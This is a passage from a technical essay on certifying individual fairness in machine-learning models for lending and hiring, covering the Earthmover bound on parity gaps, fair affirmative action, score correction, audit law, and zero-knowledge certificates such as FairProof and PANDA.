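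The proof covers only the neighbourhoods of those 100 people. Two people count as similar if they differ only in protected attributes, or also slightly in one other feature, such as one hour of work a week. Across nine combinations of dataset and attribute, the average share of the 100 people with a violation fell from 9.2% to zero, as the proof guarantees. In the full datasets, where there is no guarantee, the share fell from 10.6% to 0.43%. The average repair took 18 seconds and lowered accuracy by 2.3 percentage points.

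Dedicated search tools still found violations after repair. The researchers ran four of them on each model before and after repair, and on average the tools found 5% to 16% as many violations afterward. When ProF repaired an Adult model for race, one tool still found 74% as many. ProF is therefore useful for provably fixing known cases, but the owner still has to run a global verifier on the repaired network to check how it treats everyone else.

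### The cost in accuracy

The next table compares accuracy with and without fairness training or repair. For Benussi and colleagues, the starting point is a network trained without the sensitive columns.

| Method | Dataset | Attribute | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Sun | Law School | gender | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Zhang and Sun | Health | gender | 80.7% | 80.7% |
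| Zhang and Sun | COMPAS | race | 72.5% | 67.8% |
| ProF | Bank marketing | age | 89.5% | 89.4% |
| ProF | COMPAS | race | 73.9% | 72.5% |
| ProF | Adult | race | 85.2% | 82.1% |
| Benussi and colleagues | Credit default | sex | 81.7% | 77.9% |
| Benussi and colleagues | Adult | sex and race | 83.1% | 71.5% |

The loss in accuracy depends first on how much useful information the similarity rule removes. If group doesn't help predict repayment once income and savings are known, ignoring it doesn't reduce accuracy. A rule that also discounts everything correlated with group, as the Mahalanobis metric does, may remove information that the model needs.

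Mistreated people are often close to the cut-off, where changing a decision barely reduces accuracy. For example, a repair might reverse the decision for 5% of applicants, when the original model was right about 55% of them. The repaired model is right about the other 45%, so overall accuracy falls by half a percentage point.

The method matters as well. Both COMPAS rows concern race, but one method lost almost five percentage points and the other lost 1.4. ProF's repaired model showed no violations in the full dataset or in 100,000 random inputs, so fairness between races cannot by itself explain the larger loss. (The two experiments started from different networks.)

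Some of the apparent loss of accuracy comes from the way researchers measure it. Benussi and colleagues' Adult networks lost 11.6 points of ordinary accuracy, but their balanced accuracy rose from 71.8% to 76.1%. With 24% high earners in the data, those figures imply that the original networks correctly classified about half of the high earners and 93% of the low earners, while the fair networks correctly classified about 85% of the high earners and 67% of the low earners. The fair networks labelled roughly 45% of people as high earners, up from 17%. Moving the classification cut-off could produce a similar shift, so the loss is not simply a result of treating similar people alike.

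The labels may also be unfair. If past loan officers refused good applicants from one group and the bank trains on their decisions, a fairer model is marked wrong each time it disagrees with them.

### When a model passes by becoming flat

A model can also pass by responding less to everything. ProF's repair of the small network works partly this way. Scores in the neighbourhood range over 1.6 before the repair and over about 0.8 with weights of 0.051. The first stage of ProF rewards narrow ranges in the hidden layer, and shrinking every hidden value is one way to get them.

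Repair taken to the extreme makes a model give everyone the same answer, and ProF's results on German Credit look like this. The original model was right in 72.7% of test cases. ProF repaired it separately for gender and for age, and each repaired model was right in 209 of 300 cases (69.7%) and showed no violation in 100,000 random inputs. Approving everybody would produce almost the same figures, as with LCIFR's model for the same dataset.

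Benussi and colleagues' training can flatten scores in a less obvious way, because its fairness term shrinks if all scores move closer together, even when no decision changes. Only the ordinary loss counteracts this. In their Adult results, the average certified gap was 0.006 at ε = 0.2. By the earlier chain argument, a feature that runs from 0 to 1 with full weight in the metric can then change the score by at most 5 × 0.006 = 0.03. The networks must therefore rely mostly on categories such as occupation, or keep their scores in a narrow band around the cut-off.

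They also report that, for networks with more than one hidden layer, their certified gaps were on average 27,739 times smaller than SenSR's. Since these outputs can hardly differ by more than 1, at least one network must have had a gap below about 0.00004. A ratio that large is better evidence that the network's output was nearly constant than that the network had become much fairer.

Ordinary accuracy can hide these problems, especially when one outcome is common. The share of positive answers and the balanced accuracy show when a model gives everyone the same answer. Detecting compressed scores requires a different check, such as dividing δ by the spread of scores in the test data, because compression shrinks both by the same factor.

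Neither check shows whether a model has stopped using one relevant feature, such as income. To test this, the bank can vary income across its whole range for a sample of applicants and see whether the score changes. If it does not, two people with very different incomes may get the same answer, which an individual fairness certificate does not rule out.

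## Checking group outcomes alongside the certificate

A model can have a global certificate of individual fairness and still approve one group far more often than another. Suppose a bank scales incomes from 0 to 1, measures the distance between two applicants by the difference in their incomes, and approves each applicant with a probability equal to income. Any two applicants' chances of approval then differ by exactly the distance between them, so the bank meets the Lipschitz condition. If half of group S have an income of 0.4 and half have 0.6, while half of group T have 0.6 and half have 0.8, the bank approves 50% of S and 70% of T on average.

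### How large the gap can get

The gap in approval rates, or parity gap, is 0.2 here. Dwork and colleagues proved that under the Lipschitz condition it can never exceed the Earthmover (or Wasserstein) distance between the groups. Here that is the lowest average distance between partners that anyone can achieve by pairing each member of S with a member of T. (If the groups differ in size, one person can count as several fractions with different partners.)

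In the example, pairing 0.4 with 0.6 and 0.6 with 0.8 gives an average difference of 0.2. Pairing the people at 0.6 with each other leaves 0.4 to pair with 0.8, so the differences are 0 and 0.4, and their average is again 0.2. No other pairing gives a smaller average.

The proof takes four steps:

1. Choose any pairing. Everybody appears in it once, so the parity gap equals the average, over all pairs, of the difference between the two partners' chances.
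2. By the Lipschitz condition, the difference within each pair is at most the distance between the partners.
3. The parity gap is therefore at most the average distance within the pairs.
4. This holds for every pairing, including the one with the lowest average, which is the Earthmover distance.

Dwork and colleagues also show that if no two people are more than 1 apart, some fair classifier reaches the limit. Their proof uses linear programming duality, a standard theorem about optimisation, which implies that the lowest average distance equals the largest gap that any scores satisfying the Lipschitz condition can produce. Those scores might lie outside the range from 0 to 1, but subtracting the lowest score from everybody's score makes the lowest 0 without changing the gap. The highest is then at most 1, because two people's scores differ by no more than the distance between them, so the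 scores are valid probabilities. In the example, the bank's own rule already reaches the limit.

The Earthmover distance depends on the metric and the applicants but not on the model, so a regulator can calculate it before anyone trains a model. If it is zero, every classifier that satisfies the condition has parity. If it is 0.5, the certificate alone permits a gap of 50 percentage points. The actual gap may be much smaller. For example, a bank that approves everybody has no gap.

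### The limit for ε-δ certificates

An ε-δ certificate limits the difference only between people within ε of each other, so the calculation has to treat everyone else separately. Suppose the bank can pair up the two groups so that a share p of the pairs are within ε. The scores in those pairs differ by at most δ. In the other pairs they can differ by as much as 1, the full range of the scale. Averaging over all pairs gives

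gap in average scores ≤ p × δ + (1 − p).

With p = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the limit is 0.09 + 0.10 = 0.19. The 0.10 comes from the 10% of people who have no close counterpart in the other group, so even a certificate with δ = 0 would only lower the limit to 0.10. The argument works only if the certificate is global or at least one person in each close pair has a local certificate.

This limit can be very loose. For the income example with ε = δ = 0.05, at most half of the pairs can be within ε, which gives a limit of 0.525 when the true gap is 0.2. If a global certificate covers all the incomes in between, the chain argument from earlier gives a tighter limit. If we pair 0.4 with 0.6 and 0.6 with 0.8, the incomes in each pair are four steps of 0.05 apart, so their scores differ by at most 4 × 0.05 = 0.2, which equals the true gap.

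A small gap in average scores does not guarantee a small gap in approval rates, unless the bank uses the score as the probability of approval. If everyone in S scores 0.49 and everyone in T scores 0.51, the averages differ by 0.02, but with a cut-off at 0.5 the bank rejects all of S and approves all of T. For a model with a cut-off, the certificate has to cover the decisions, not just the scores. Similar people then get the same decision, so δ is zero and the gap in approval rates is at most 1 − p.

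The postcode model from earlier has a perfect certificate of this kind under the metric that lets only group vary. Consider its applicants with an income of 0.6 and savings of 0.4. A close pair with one applicant from each group must share a postcode. Since 90% of group 1 and 10% of group 0 live in postcode 1, close pairs can cover at most 10% of each group there and another 10% in postcode 0. So p is 0.2 and the limit is 0.8. The actual approval rates are 90% and 10%, a difference equal to the limit.

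### Fair affirmative action

The simplest way to restore parity in the income example is to raise the approval chance of everyone in S by 20 percentage points. Both groups then have an approval rate of 70%. But an applicant from S with an income of 0.6 now has an 80% chance of approval, while an applicant from T with the same income has a 60% chance.

Dwork and colleagues describe a more extreme case. A lender shows one advertisement with good terms and another with worse terms. In a population of 100, ten people belong to group S and 90 to group T. The metric divides them into two clusters, roughly by credit score. The low cluster has nine people from S and nine from T, and the high cluster has one from S and 81 from T. The Lipschitz condition lets the lender treat the clusters differently, so the low cluster can be shown the worse advertisement. A lender hostile to S can replace that advertisement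 with an insulting one, which drives away nine-tenths of S but only a tenth of T.

Requiring parity as well as the Lipschitz condition would stop this, but the lender would then have to treat everybody almost identically, whatever their ability to repay. The members of S in the low cluster would need to see the good offer about as often as T does, and so would their neighbours from T.

The compromise that Dwork and colleagues call fair affirmative action requires parity and keeps the Lipschitz condition within each group, but relaxes it between the groups. The first step gives each member of S a weighted mix of counterparts in T. Similar members of S must get similar mixes, together the mixes must cover T evenly, and the average distance between members of S and their counterparts should be as small as possible. The second step finds the best fair classifier for T alone, using a loss that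 includes the effect on S. Each member of S then gets the average treatment of the counterparts in their mix.

The result has parity up to a chosen tolerance, but some cross-group pairs can still differ by more than the metric allows. Each member of S has a largest such excess across all members of T, and the average of these excesses over S is at most the average distance from members of S to their counterparts in the first step. Dwork and colleagues think relaxing the condition between groups also makes sense when distances across groups are less reliable than distances within them. They mention adjusting the metric itself as an alternative.

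Unlike a flat bonus, the procedure in the income example gives each member of S a mix of counterparts in T, and the mixes of two members who are 0.2 apart must overlap by at least 80%. If the applicant with an income of 0.4 gets 60% lower-income and 40% higher-income counterparts, the one with an income of 0.6 can at best get 40% lower-income and 60% higher-income. If the bank still approves members of T by income, the two applicants' chances of approval are 68% and 72%.

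Parity holds, and the two people with an income of 0.6 now differ by 12 percentage points instead of 20. But the method levels the applicants in S so much that the stronger one has hardly any advantage over the weaker one, even though Dwork and colleagues designed it partly to prevent the self-fulfilling prophecy described earlier. A flat bonus would preserve the difference between the two applicants in S.

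### Correcting the scores of a finished model

A bank may prefer to adjust the scores of a model it already has. *On the (In)compatibility Between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (Xu and Strohmer, 2024) studies the adjustment that achieves parity with the smallest average squared change in scores. With two groups of equal size, this adjustment replaces each person's score with the average of that score and the score at the same percentile of the other group. In the income example, everyone in S goes up by 0.1 and everyone in T goes down by 0.1. Of the two applicants who both started at 0.6, the one in S ends up with 0.7 and the one in T with 0.5.

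No Lipschitz condition allows this, however large its constant, because the two people were at distance zero before the correction. Xu and Strohmer prove that the same conflict arises whenever the original scores lack parity and the correction must work for any score in either group. Making the correction partial or adding zero-mean random noise doesn't avoid the conflict, because the two people's expected scores still differ.

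The ε-δ form is more forgiving. Let L be the largest amount by which the correction moves anyone's score. If two scores start within ε of each other and each moves by at most L, they end within ε + 2L. Full parity is therefore compatible with the requirement if

δ ≥ ε + 2L.

In the example L is 0.1, so a difference of ε = 0.05 between original scores needs δ = 0.25. If the bank insists on δ = 0.15, it can safely make only half the correction, because (δ − ε) / (2L) = 0.5. Each group then moves by 0.05, and the parity gap falls from 0.2 to 0.1.

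A bank can use a similar calculation to get a weaker certificate for the corrected model without running the verifier again. If the original model has a certificate for some ε and δ that ignores group, the corrected model has one for ε and δ + 2L. In the example, full correction turns a certificate for δ = 0.05 into one for δ = 0.25.

Xu and Strohmer tested the method by predicting the grades of 20,454 law students and the crime rates of 1,994 US communities. The sensitive attributes were whether a student was white and whether more than 30% of a community was African American. The next table applies their formula to their linear models at ε = 0.1. Each entry is the smallest δ that the theory guarantees, in the units of the prediction.

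| Share of the correction made | Law students | Communities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 30% | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| 60% | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| 90% | 1.74 | 1.98 |

The guarantee weakens quickly, but these figures probably overstate how much. Among the law students, the original disparity was only about 0.10 on the paper's measure, which is based on typical distances between the groups' score distributions. The calculated L was 0.959, more than nine times as large. Xu and Strohmer calculate L by adding the largest shift in a group's average to a worst-case figure for how far the correction stretches scores, and few people's scores are likely to move nearly that much. A bank that needs a realistic δ should run a verifier on the corrected model.

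Little other evidence is on a common scale. Benítez-Peña and colleagues list 16 works that address both kinds of fairness, nine of them with public code. They compare the works' datasets and computing requirements but not the size of the trade-offs. Most of the experiments use the Adult, COMPAS or German Credit data, and only one work systematically analyses computing requirements together with fairness and accuracy.

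### Whether the conflict is real

Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that the two kinds of fairness do not conflict in principle, and that they appear to conflict because people apply the measures without stating why the groups differ. Suppose a college believes that applicants from group A face obstacles that lower their SAT scores by 100 points on average. It can act on that belief either by requiring equal admission rates or by using a metric that treats a 1500 from group A as similar to a 1600 from group B.

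If the college believes instead that the difference reflects personal choices, it can compare raw scores. Or it can use a group criterion called equal calibration, which requires that students given a 70% chance of graduating actually graduate at the same rate in both groups. Binns accepts that a raw metric conflicts with parity, but attributes the conflict to the opposing beliefs behind the two measures. When a rejected applicant from group B complains that someone from group A got in with a lower score, the underlying dispute is over whether the obstacles exist.

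This explains many arguments about admissions, but the conflict can also arise from a single consistent belief. Suppose the bank attributes half of the income difference between S and T to injustice and adds 0.1 to every income in S. The Earthmover distance falls from 0.2 to 0.1, so a fair model can have a parity gap of 0.1, and closing that gap would require treating some similar people differently. Binns could reply that full parity is the wrong group criterion for a bank with this belief, which seems right. The bank then needs to choose and defend a criterion that permits a gap of 0.1.

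Matching the averages may not be enough either. If half the adjusted incomes in S were 0.5 and half were 0.9, their average would equal T's average of 0.7, but the Earthmover distance would still be 0.1.

Benítez-Peña and colleagues argue that the conflict reflects "deeper normative tensions" and is not merely technical. Their position is closer to Binns's than it sounds, since Binns also sees the disagreement as one about values. Neither side disputes the mathematics. Once a bank has fixed its metric and its group criterion, whether the two are compatible for its applicants doesn't depend on why the bank chose them.

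Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, give a causal version of Binns's argument. They describe a fictitious world in which protected attributes have no effect on the outcome, either directly or through other features. In that world, groups repay at equal rates, and a model trained on its data can satisfy parity, equalised odds and individual fairness together. An analyst has to estimate what each applicant's features would have been there. Leininger and colleagues tested two estimation methods on simulated data and US mortgage records, and report that both largely removed the trade-offs.

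This approach measures similarity in the imagined world. Two real applicants with the same income may have different adjusted incomes if they belong to different groups, and they can then get different decisions. The model would therefore fail certification under a metric that compares actual incomes. The approach avoids the conflict only by adjusting incomes, so the result is only as credible as the causal assumptions behind the adjustment, including the strong assumption that the groups would have identical repayment rates without injustice.

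Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, would drop the individual criterion, mainly because nobody has a principled way to choose the similarity metric. If a second model selects the features that best predict repayment and defines similarity by them, that model may also be unfair, and checking it with the Lipschitz condition would require another metric. Equally accurate models may also select different features and so classify different people as similar. Eva adds Fleisher's objections about biased arbiters and hidden moral judgements.

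Eva argues that groups do have a natural measure of similarity, the base rate, which is how often a group's members actually have the trait that the model predicts. Base rate tracking requires the gap between two groups' average scores to equal the gap between their base rates. If 50% of S and 70% of T repay their loans, the bank's original scores pass, and adding 0.2 to every score in S makes them fail. If instead 60% of S repay, with T still at 70%, the original gap of 0.2 is twice the gap between the base rates.

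Eva concedes that this criterion misses unfairness within a group. Swapping the scores of a well-qualified and a badly qualified member of S doesn't change the group's average. Eva answers that other group criteria, such as equal error rates, would detect the problem if the model did this to many people. A single swap would hardly affect those criteria, but a global certificate with a suitable metric and a small δ would rule it out.

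Combining the criteria also causes trouble, because base rate tracking clashes with equalised odds, as Eva acknowledges in a footnote. The reason is easiest to see with scores. Suppose people who repay have an average score of t in both groups, and people who default have an average score of f in both. If b is the share of a group that repays, the group's average score is b × t + (1 − b) × f. The gap between the groups is then

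(difference in base rates) × (t − f).

With base rates of 0.7 and 0.5, t = 0.8 and f = 0.4, the gap between the groups' average scores is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, but base rate tracking requires 0.2. The two match only if the base rates are equal or the model predicts perfectly. Eva mainly defends the half of the criterion that forbids a gap larger than the difference in base rates. Having the same t and f in both groups already guarantees that half.

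Base rates also depend on how people were treated and whose outcomes were recorded. Binns gives the example of bank clerks who are more lenient with men about repayment deadlines, which would make women look less reliable in the records. A bank also never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Eva's objection is strong against metrics a model has learned from data, but weaker against the short, published rules discussed earlier.

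### What audits and the law ask for

Employment audits mostly measure group outcomes. New York City's Local Law 144 requires automated hiring tools to undergo an annual independent audit that reports selection rates and impact ratios (Barach, 2026, *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*). An impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. A ratio below 0.8 breaks the four-fifths rule and suggests adverse impact, the legal term for a practice that disadvantages a group, whatever the employer intended.

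The bank in the income example would do badly in such an audit. Its approval rates of 50% and 70% give an impact ratio of 0.71, even though it satisfies the Lipschitz condition. To guarantee a ratio of at least 0.8, a certificate has to limit the gap in approval rates to a fifth of the higher rate. If the most selected group has a rate of 70%, the gap can be at most 14 percentage points, so the earlier limit of 19 points would be too loose. If a job accepts 10% of the most selected group, the gap can be at most two points. Few certificates will be that tight, so an employer has to measure the rates directly.

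US federal policy has moved away from this standard. An April 2025 executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules on disparate impact, the broader legal concept. An order cannot repeal a statute, though, and private lawsuits continue. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job seeker who says he was turned down for more than 100 positions is suing the supplier of the screening software. The case was still before a federal judge in June 2026 (Dunham, 2026, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*).

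The European Union's AI Act classifies recruitment systems as high-risk, which brings duties such as transparency and human oversight rather than numerical tests of fairness. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for these systems to December 2, 2027, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026).

A group audit can also miss a problem if it averages over too much. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions from December 2018 to December 2022. The records came from pymetrics, a company that screened candidates by their performance in online games. Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of applications from white candidates and 52.5% from Black candidates, a ratio of 0.90. The ratio for every racial group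 was above 0.8, in line with an earlier analysis by the company's researchers.

Bommasani and colleagues followed US guidelines and assessed adverse impact separately for each job. They counted a position as having adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 136 met both conditions. After a correction for multiple tests, 82 remained, or 10.6% of the 772. Positions with adverse impact against Black applicants received about 26% of all applications from Black candidates. The figures cover only applicants who reported their race, about 40% of the total.

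Bana explained the pattern to Dunham with a model that favours one group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs. Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 white candidates apply for each type of job. The model selects 70% of the Black candidates for warehouse jobs and 30% for finance jobs, and it selects 50% of the white candidates for both. Across both types of job, it selects 50% of each group, so the ratio of the Black selection rate to the white selection rate is 1. For finance jobs alone, the ratio is 0.6.

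The study compares groups and does not look for violations of individual fairness. But the pymetrics models scored applicants only on how they played the games, so each model would get a perfect certificate under the metric that lets only race vary. Even with such a certificate and a clean pooled audit, an employer needs to check each job separately.

An employer that fails an audit still has to find out which decisions caused the failure. Barach's tool resets a candidate's protected attributes and known proxies to the values of the advantaged group, runs the scoring system again, and flags the decision if it changes. On the Adult data, reviewing the 5% of decisions whose scores changed most found 55% of the candidates who would otherwise have advanced, compared with 6% when reviewing by group membership. This comparison favors the tool because the same reset also defines which candidates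 count as harmed, but the tool still gives a human reviewer specific cases to examine.

Reversing the flagged decisions raised the impact ratio substantially but left it below the legal threshold. Barach attributes the remaining disparity to proxies among the features that the test treated as merit, such as education and working hours. The Earthmover theorem allows this, since a model can treat similar people alike and still reproduce any group differences that the metric accepts as relevant.

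The employer could close the remaining gap with a separate cut-off for each group, but two people with the same score would then get different decisions. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (Wu, Blume and Yeung, 2025) discusses this objection under the name "latent affirmative action". The Civil Rights Act of 1991 also forbids US employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs by race or sex. To close the gap, they have to change what the model measures, for example by dropping a feature that contributes to the gap but does little to predict job performance.

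## Judging a certificate issued by someone else

A rejected applicant, an auditor or a regulator often has to judge a certificate from a bank that also trained the model, picked the similarity metric, set the tolerances and ran the verifier. The proof may be correct but apply to a model that the bank no longer uses.

### What to look for

A certificate has to identify the exact model, not just give a name such as "credit model 4", because the bank can retrain the model and keep the name. It also has to specify which output the proof covers. In the loan example, the score passes with δ = 0.1 but the decisions fail, so whether "the loan model is certified" is true depends on which output is meant.

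A certificate should state its metric and tolerances in units that people can interpret. If incomes are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a difference of 0.05 is $5,000 when the scale ends at $100,000 and $50,000 when it ends at $1 million. Papers use ε and δ in conflicting ways, so a reader needs the full inequality as well as the numbers. If the metric lets only the protected attribute vary, the reader should ask whether other features act as proxies for it.

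A certificate's scope determines who can rely on it. Even if the bank reports that 97% of the people in its test data have local certificates, a rejected applicant needs a local certificate that covers their own data, or a global one. A regulator who has to approve the model before launch needs a global or population certificate.

The most important questions about the verifier are whether it is sound and whether it produced a proof or an estimate from a sample. An auditor with access to the model should run the check again, preferably with a different program, because two independent programs are unlikely to share a bug.

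None of this shows that the bank runs the certified model. It could certify one model and use another, or use different models for different customers. Publishing the weights would let anyone check, but banks treat them as trade secrets, and weights can reveal information about the people in the training data.

### FairProof: a certificate for a secret model

FairProof, a system that Yadav and colleagues presented in 2024, lets a bank prove a local certificate to each customer while keeping its model's weights secret. The bank first publishes a commitment, a short string computed from the weights that reveals nothing about them and that the bank cannot feasibly match with other weights. It then gives the customer a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. Here the statement is that the committed model gives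 this customer this answer and gives the same answer to everyone within a stated radius, whatever their group.

The radius is a straight-line distance over the features that are not sensitive. To calculate it, the bank uses the fact that ReLU units divide the space of possible applicants into regions with flat sides. Within a region no unit switches on or off, so the network reduces to a linear formula. Some of the sides lie on the decision boundary, where the answer changes. The search for the nearest one has five steps:

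1. Fix the sensitive features at one combination of values.
2. Find the region that contains the customer, and measure the distance to each of its sides.
3. Cross the nearest side into the neighbouring region, and measure the distances to that region's sides.
4. Keep crossing the nearest remaining side until it is one that lies on the decision boundary. Its distance is the radius for this combination.
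5. Repeat for every other combination, and report the smallest radius.

Yadav and colleagues reduce the computation needed for the proof by measuring the distance to the infinite plane that contains a side instead of to the side itself. This takes only simple arithmetic, and it is why the reported radius is a lower bound.

However, the last step can give too large a radius. The applicant in group 0 with an income of 0.6 and savings of 0.4 scores 0.48 and is refused. Within group 0, the nearest point where the answer changes is about 0.03 away. With group set to 1, the same person scores 0.58 and gets the loan, and the nearest change is about 0.12 away. The published steps would give the smaller distance, 0.03, but the correct radius is zero because changing the group alone reverses the answer.

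Yadav and colleagues present their calculation as equivalent to their definition of fairness. The two are equivalent only if the model gives the customer the same answer under every combination of sensitive values, and the published steps don't include a check for this. The check takes only one more run of the model per combination, and anyone who receives such a certificate should ask whether the bank has done it.

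The cryptographic work begins before launch, when the bank publishes the commitment and computes a reference point in each region and on each side. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of units. Then, for each customer, the bank proves that:

- the starting region contains the customer and follows from the committed weights;
- the distances are correct;
- each new region borders the previous one, which means that exactly one unit has switched on or off between them;
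- the search always took the nearest side first, and stopped at the decision boundary;
- the reported radius is the smallest over all combinations, and the prediction is the committed model's own.

Yadav and colleagues tried this on six networks, each with two hidden layers. The next table gives average times over 100 people, without parallel computing.

| Dataset | Units in the two hidden layers | Minutes to prove, per person | Sides examined |
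|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 2 and 4 | 1.17 | 13 |
| German Credit | 4 and 2 | 4.90 | 40 |
| Credit default | 2 and 4 | 2.08 | 25 |
| Credit default | 4 and 2 | 3.52 | 28 |
| Adult | 4 and 2 | 3.94 | 41 |
| Adult | 8 and 2 | 3.94 | 38 |

The bank can do a further 0.7 to 3.6 minutes of work in advance. The proof is small, at 43.5 kilobytes for German Credit, and the customer's computer can check it within seconds. But the 1.17 minutes that the paper highlights is the shortest of the six times, and these networks have at most ten hidden units. At 4.9 minutes each, proofs for 10,000 applicants would take 34 days on one processor core, although a bank could spread the work over many cores.

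The researchers also report that fair models had larger radii than unfair ones, where "fair" meant trained with a stronger penalty on large weights. Such a penalty tends to flatten a model, and a flatter model can have larger radii for reasons unrelated to discrimination.

The secrecy is also limited, because the proof reveals how many sides the search examined and customers learn the radius. Someone who collected enough radii could work out roughly where the decision boundary lies. Yadav and colleagues also did not implement the commitments, which are needed to show that the bank uses one model for everybody. The bank has to publish a single commitment where all customers can see it, because otherwise it could give each customer a different commitment and use a different model for each.

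### Audits on data that the company has seen

Many other cryptographic systems prove that a hidden model does well on a particular test dataset. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that such a proof can be correct but almost worthless. If a company sees the test data before it commits to a model, it can build one that behaves well on those records and badly on everyone else's, and the cryptography then guarantees that customers get that model.

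In one experiment, a decision tree passed an audit that required 99% accuracy but was less than 30% accurate on new people from the same population. In another, the approval rates for men and women were almost equal on the audit data but differed by nearly 100 percentage points on new data. Standard statistical comparisons of the training data with the audit data did not reveal the manipulation. In some tests, the company needed to know only a small part of the audit data.

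Luck and colleagues examined nine published systems and found six at least partly vulnerable. Some let the company supply the data, and others suggest auditing on public datasets, which any company can study beforehand. The researchers stress that the cryptography is technically correct. But the proofs cover only the records in the test, and an auditor wants to know how the model will treat future customers.

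FairProof is not vulnerable in this way because it uses no test dataset. Each proof covers all inputs near one customer. But Luck and colleagues point out that the bank can produce these certificates only once people apply, so FairProof offers no guarantee before launch. It also covers only people who have already submitted a query. A global certificate has neither limitation. A population certificate needs the same caution as the other audits if the bank knew the sample in advance.

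The remedy is for the company to commit to its model before the auditor draws a fresh random sample. The company then proves how the committed model performs on that sample. Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most 5% and draws 10,000 records. By the formula in the paper, the auditor can pass every model with up to 7% errors in the sample. A model with a true error rate of 5% or less then has at most a 0.1% chance of failing, and one with a true rate above 9% has at most a 0.1% chance of passing. Models with true rates between 5% and 9% could pass or fail. The paper derives a similar result for statistical parity. Each audit needs a new sample because the company learns the old one during the audit, and this may be the largest practical drawback.

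### Proofs for larger networks

*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that FairProof's approach works only for networks with around 100 parameters. Their own system, PANDA, which they presented in August 2026, has handled 2.9 million parameters. It builds on CROWN, the linear-bound method behind the α,β-CROWN verifier described earlier. PANDA's computation grows polynomially with the number of units, whereas the number of regions that FairProof has to prepare can grow exponentially.

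Much of the saving comes from having the bank search for good linear bounds in private and prove only that they are valid. For a unit with an S-shaped curve, this means showing that a line stays above the curve over a whole interval. The gap between them is smallest either at an end of the interval or at a point where the curve is as steep as the line, and an S-shaped curve has at most two such points. Checking at most four points therefore proves the bound for the whole interval.

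For the largest ReLU network, which recognises handwritten digits, a proof took just under four minutes to produce and ten seconds to check. With S-shaped units, producing the proof took about five and a half minutes. On FairProof's ten-unit network for the Adult data, Zhong and colleagues needed 35 seconds, compared with 66 for FairProof including the advance work. FairProof's proof was 19 kilobytes, compared with 4 megabytes for theirs, and was faster to check.

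That comparison, the only fairness test in the paper, used a single person's record. The other tests concern robustness, for example whether a small change to a medical query alters its classification. To certify individual fairness, a bank would have to repeat the proof for each combination of sensitive values and show that the answers agree. The timings also come from versions of the cryptographic protocols that do not hide the weights. Zhong and colleagues expect versions that hide them to take longer by only a small constant factor.

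PANDA can prove only what CROWN can, and CROWN, like many verifiers, is incomplete. It certified 54 of 100 cases for the medical queries, 18 of 100 for a simulated moon lander, and 3 of 100 for a model that detects text written by robots.

### When the running system differs from the proof

Zero-knowledge proofs work with whole numbers, so PANDA multiplies the network's values by scaling factors and rounds them. The proof covers this rounded calculation, but the bank runs the original network. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved that the rounded bounds hold even for the rounded network. In their tests, PANDA certified every case that CROWN did. They describe the differences between the two sets of bounds as single-digit percentages, but they report 12.6% for the Adult network, the one that matters most here, where they also used coarser rounding. They mention a competing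 system, Azkaban, that provably accounts for rounding, but its proofs are slower and larger.

Ordinary verifiers have related problems, caused by the differences in computer arithmetic described earlier and by optimisation solvers that stop at a tolerance. Suppose δ is 0.15, and the solver stops once it has shown that the true maximum gap is at most 0.01% larger than the largest gap it has found. If it has found a gap of 0.14999, the true maximum could be 0.150005. A verifier that compares δ with 0.14999 may therefore issue a false certificate. The verifier has to use the solver's upper bound, and should preferably leave a margin for rounding.

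Solvers also accept a 0-or-1 variable as a whole number if it is within, say, 0.00001 of one. In the encoding of a ReLU unit from earlier, the constraint y ≤ u × a forces the output to zero when a = 0. If u is 10,000 and the solver accepts a = 0.00001 as zero, the unit can output 0.1 when it should be off. This kind of error tends to produce false alarms.

Much larger differences can come from the code around the model. Suppose some applicants leave the savings field blank, and the bank's software fills in the average for their group, which is 0.3 for group 0 and 0.5 for group 1. If two of these applicants submit forms that differ only in group, the model receives different savings values for them, which adds 0.06 to the difference between their scores. A certificate for the model alone doesn't cover this, so an auditor should ask for one that covers every step from the form to the decision.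 If staff can override the automated decision, the auditor has to examine their decisions separately.

### What a valid certificate leaves open

Even if the proof is correct and the bank runs exactly the certified system, the model may still be unfair. Ruoss and colleagues, who developed LCIFR, concede that individual fairness allows a model to treat everybody equally badly. Fleisher uses this to argue against defining fairness as individual fairness. In one of his examples, the developers of a tool that predicts reoffending raise every defendant's risk score by the same large amount, for no reason. Similar defendants still get similar scores, but each of them has good reason to complain. Fleisher concludes that similar treatment is at best necessary for fairness. The stronger claim, that it is sufficient, seems hard to defend.

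The loan bank could do the same by subtracting 0.2 from every score. The differences between scores would stay the same, so the certificate for the score would remain valid. With evenly spread incomes and savings and two groups of equal size, the approval rate would fall from 50% to 18%. Fleisher recommends combining individual fairness with group criteria, but comparing the groups' average scores would not catch this either, because both averages fall by 0.2. The bank has to compare the scores with actual repayments. If it presents the score as a probability of repayment, about 40% of people with a score of 0.4 should repay, and a much higher share would reveal that the scores had been lowered.

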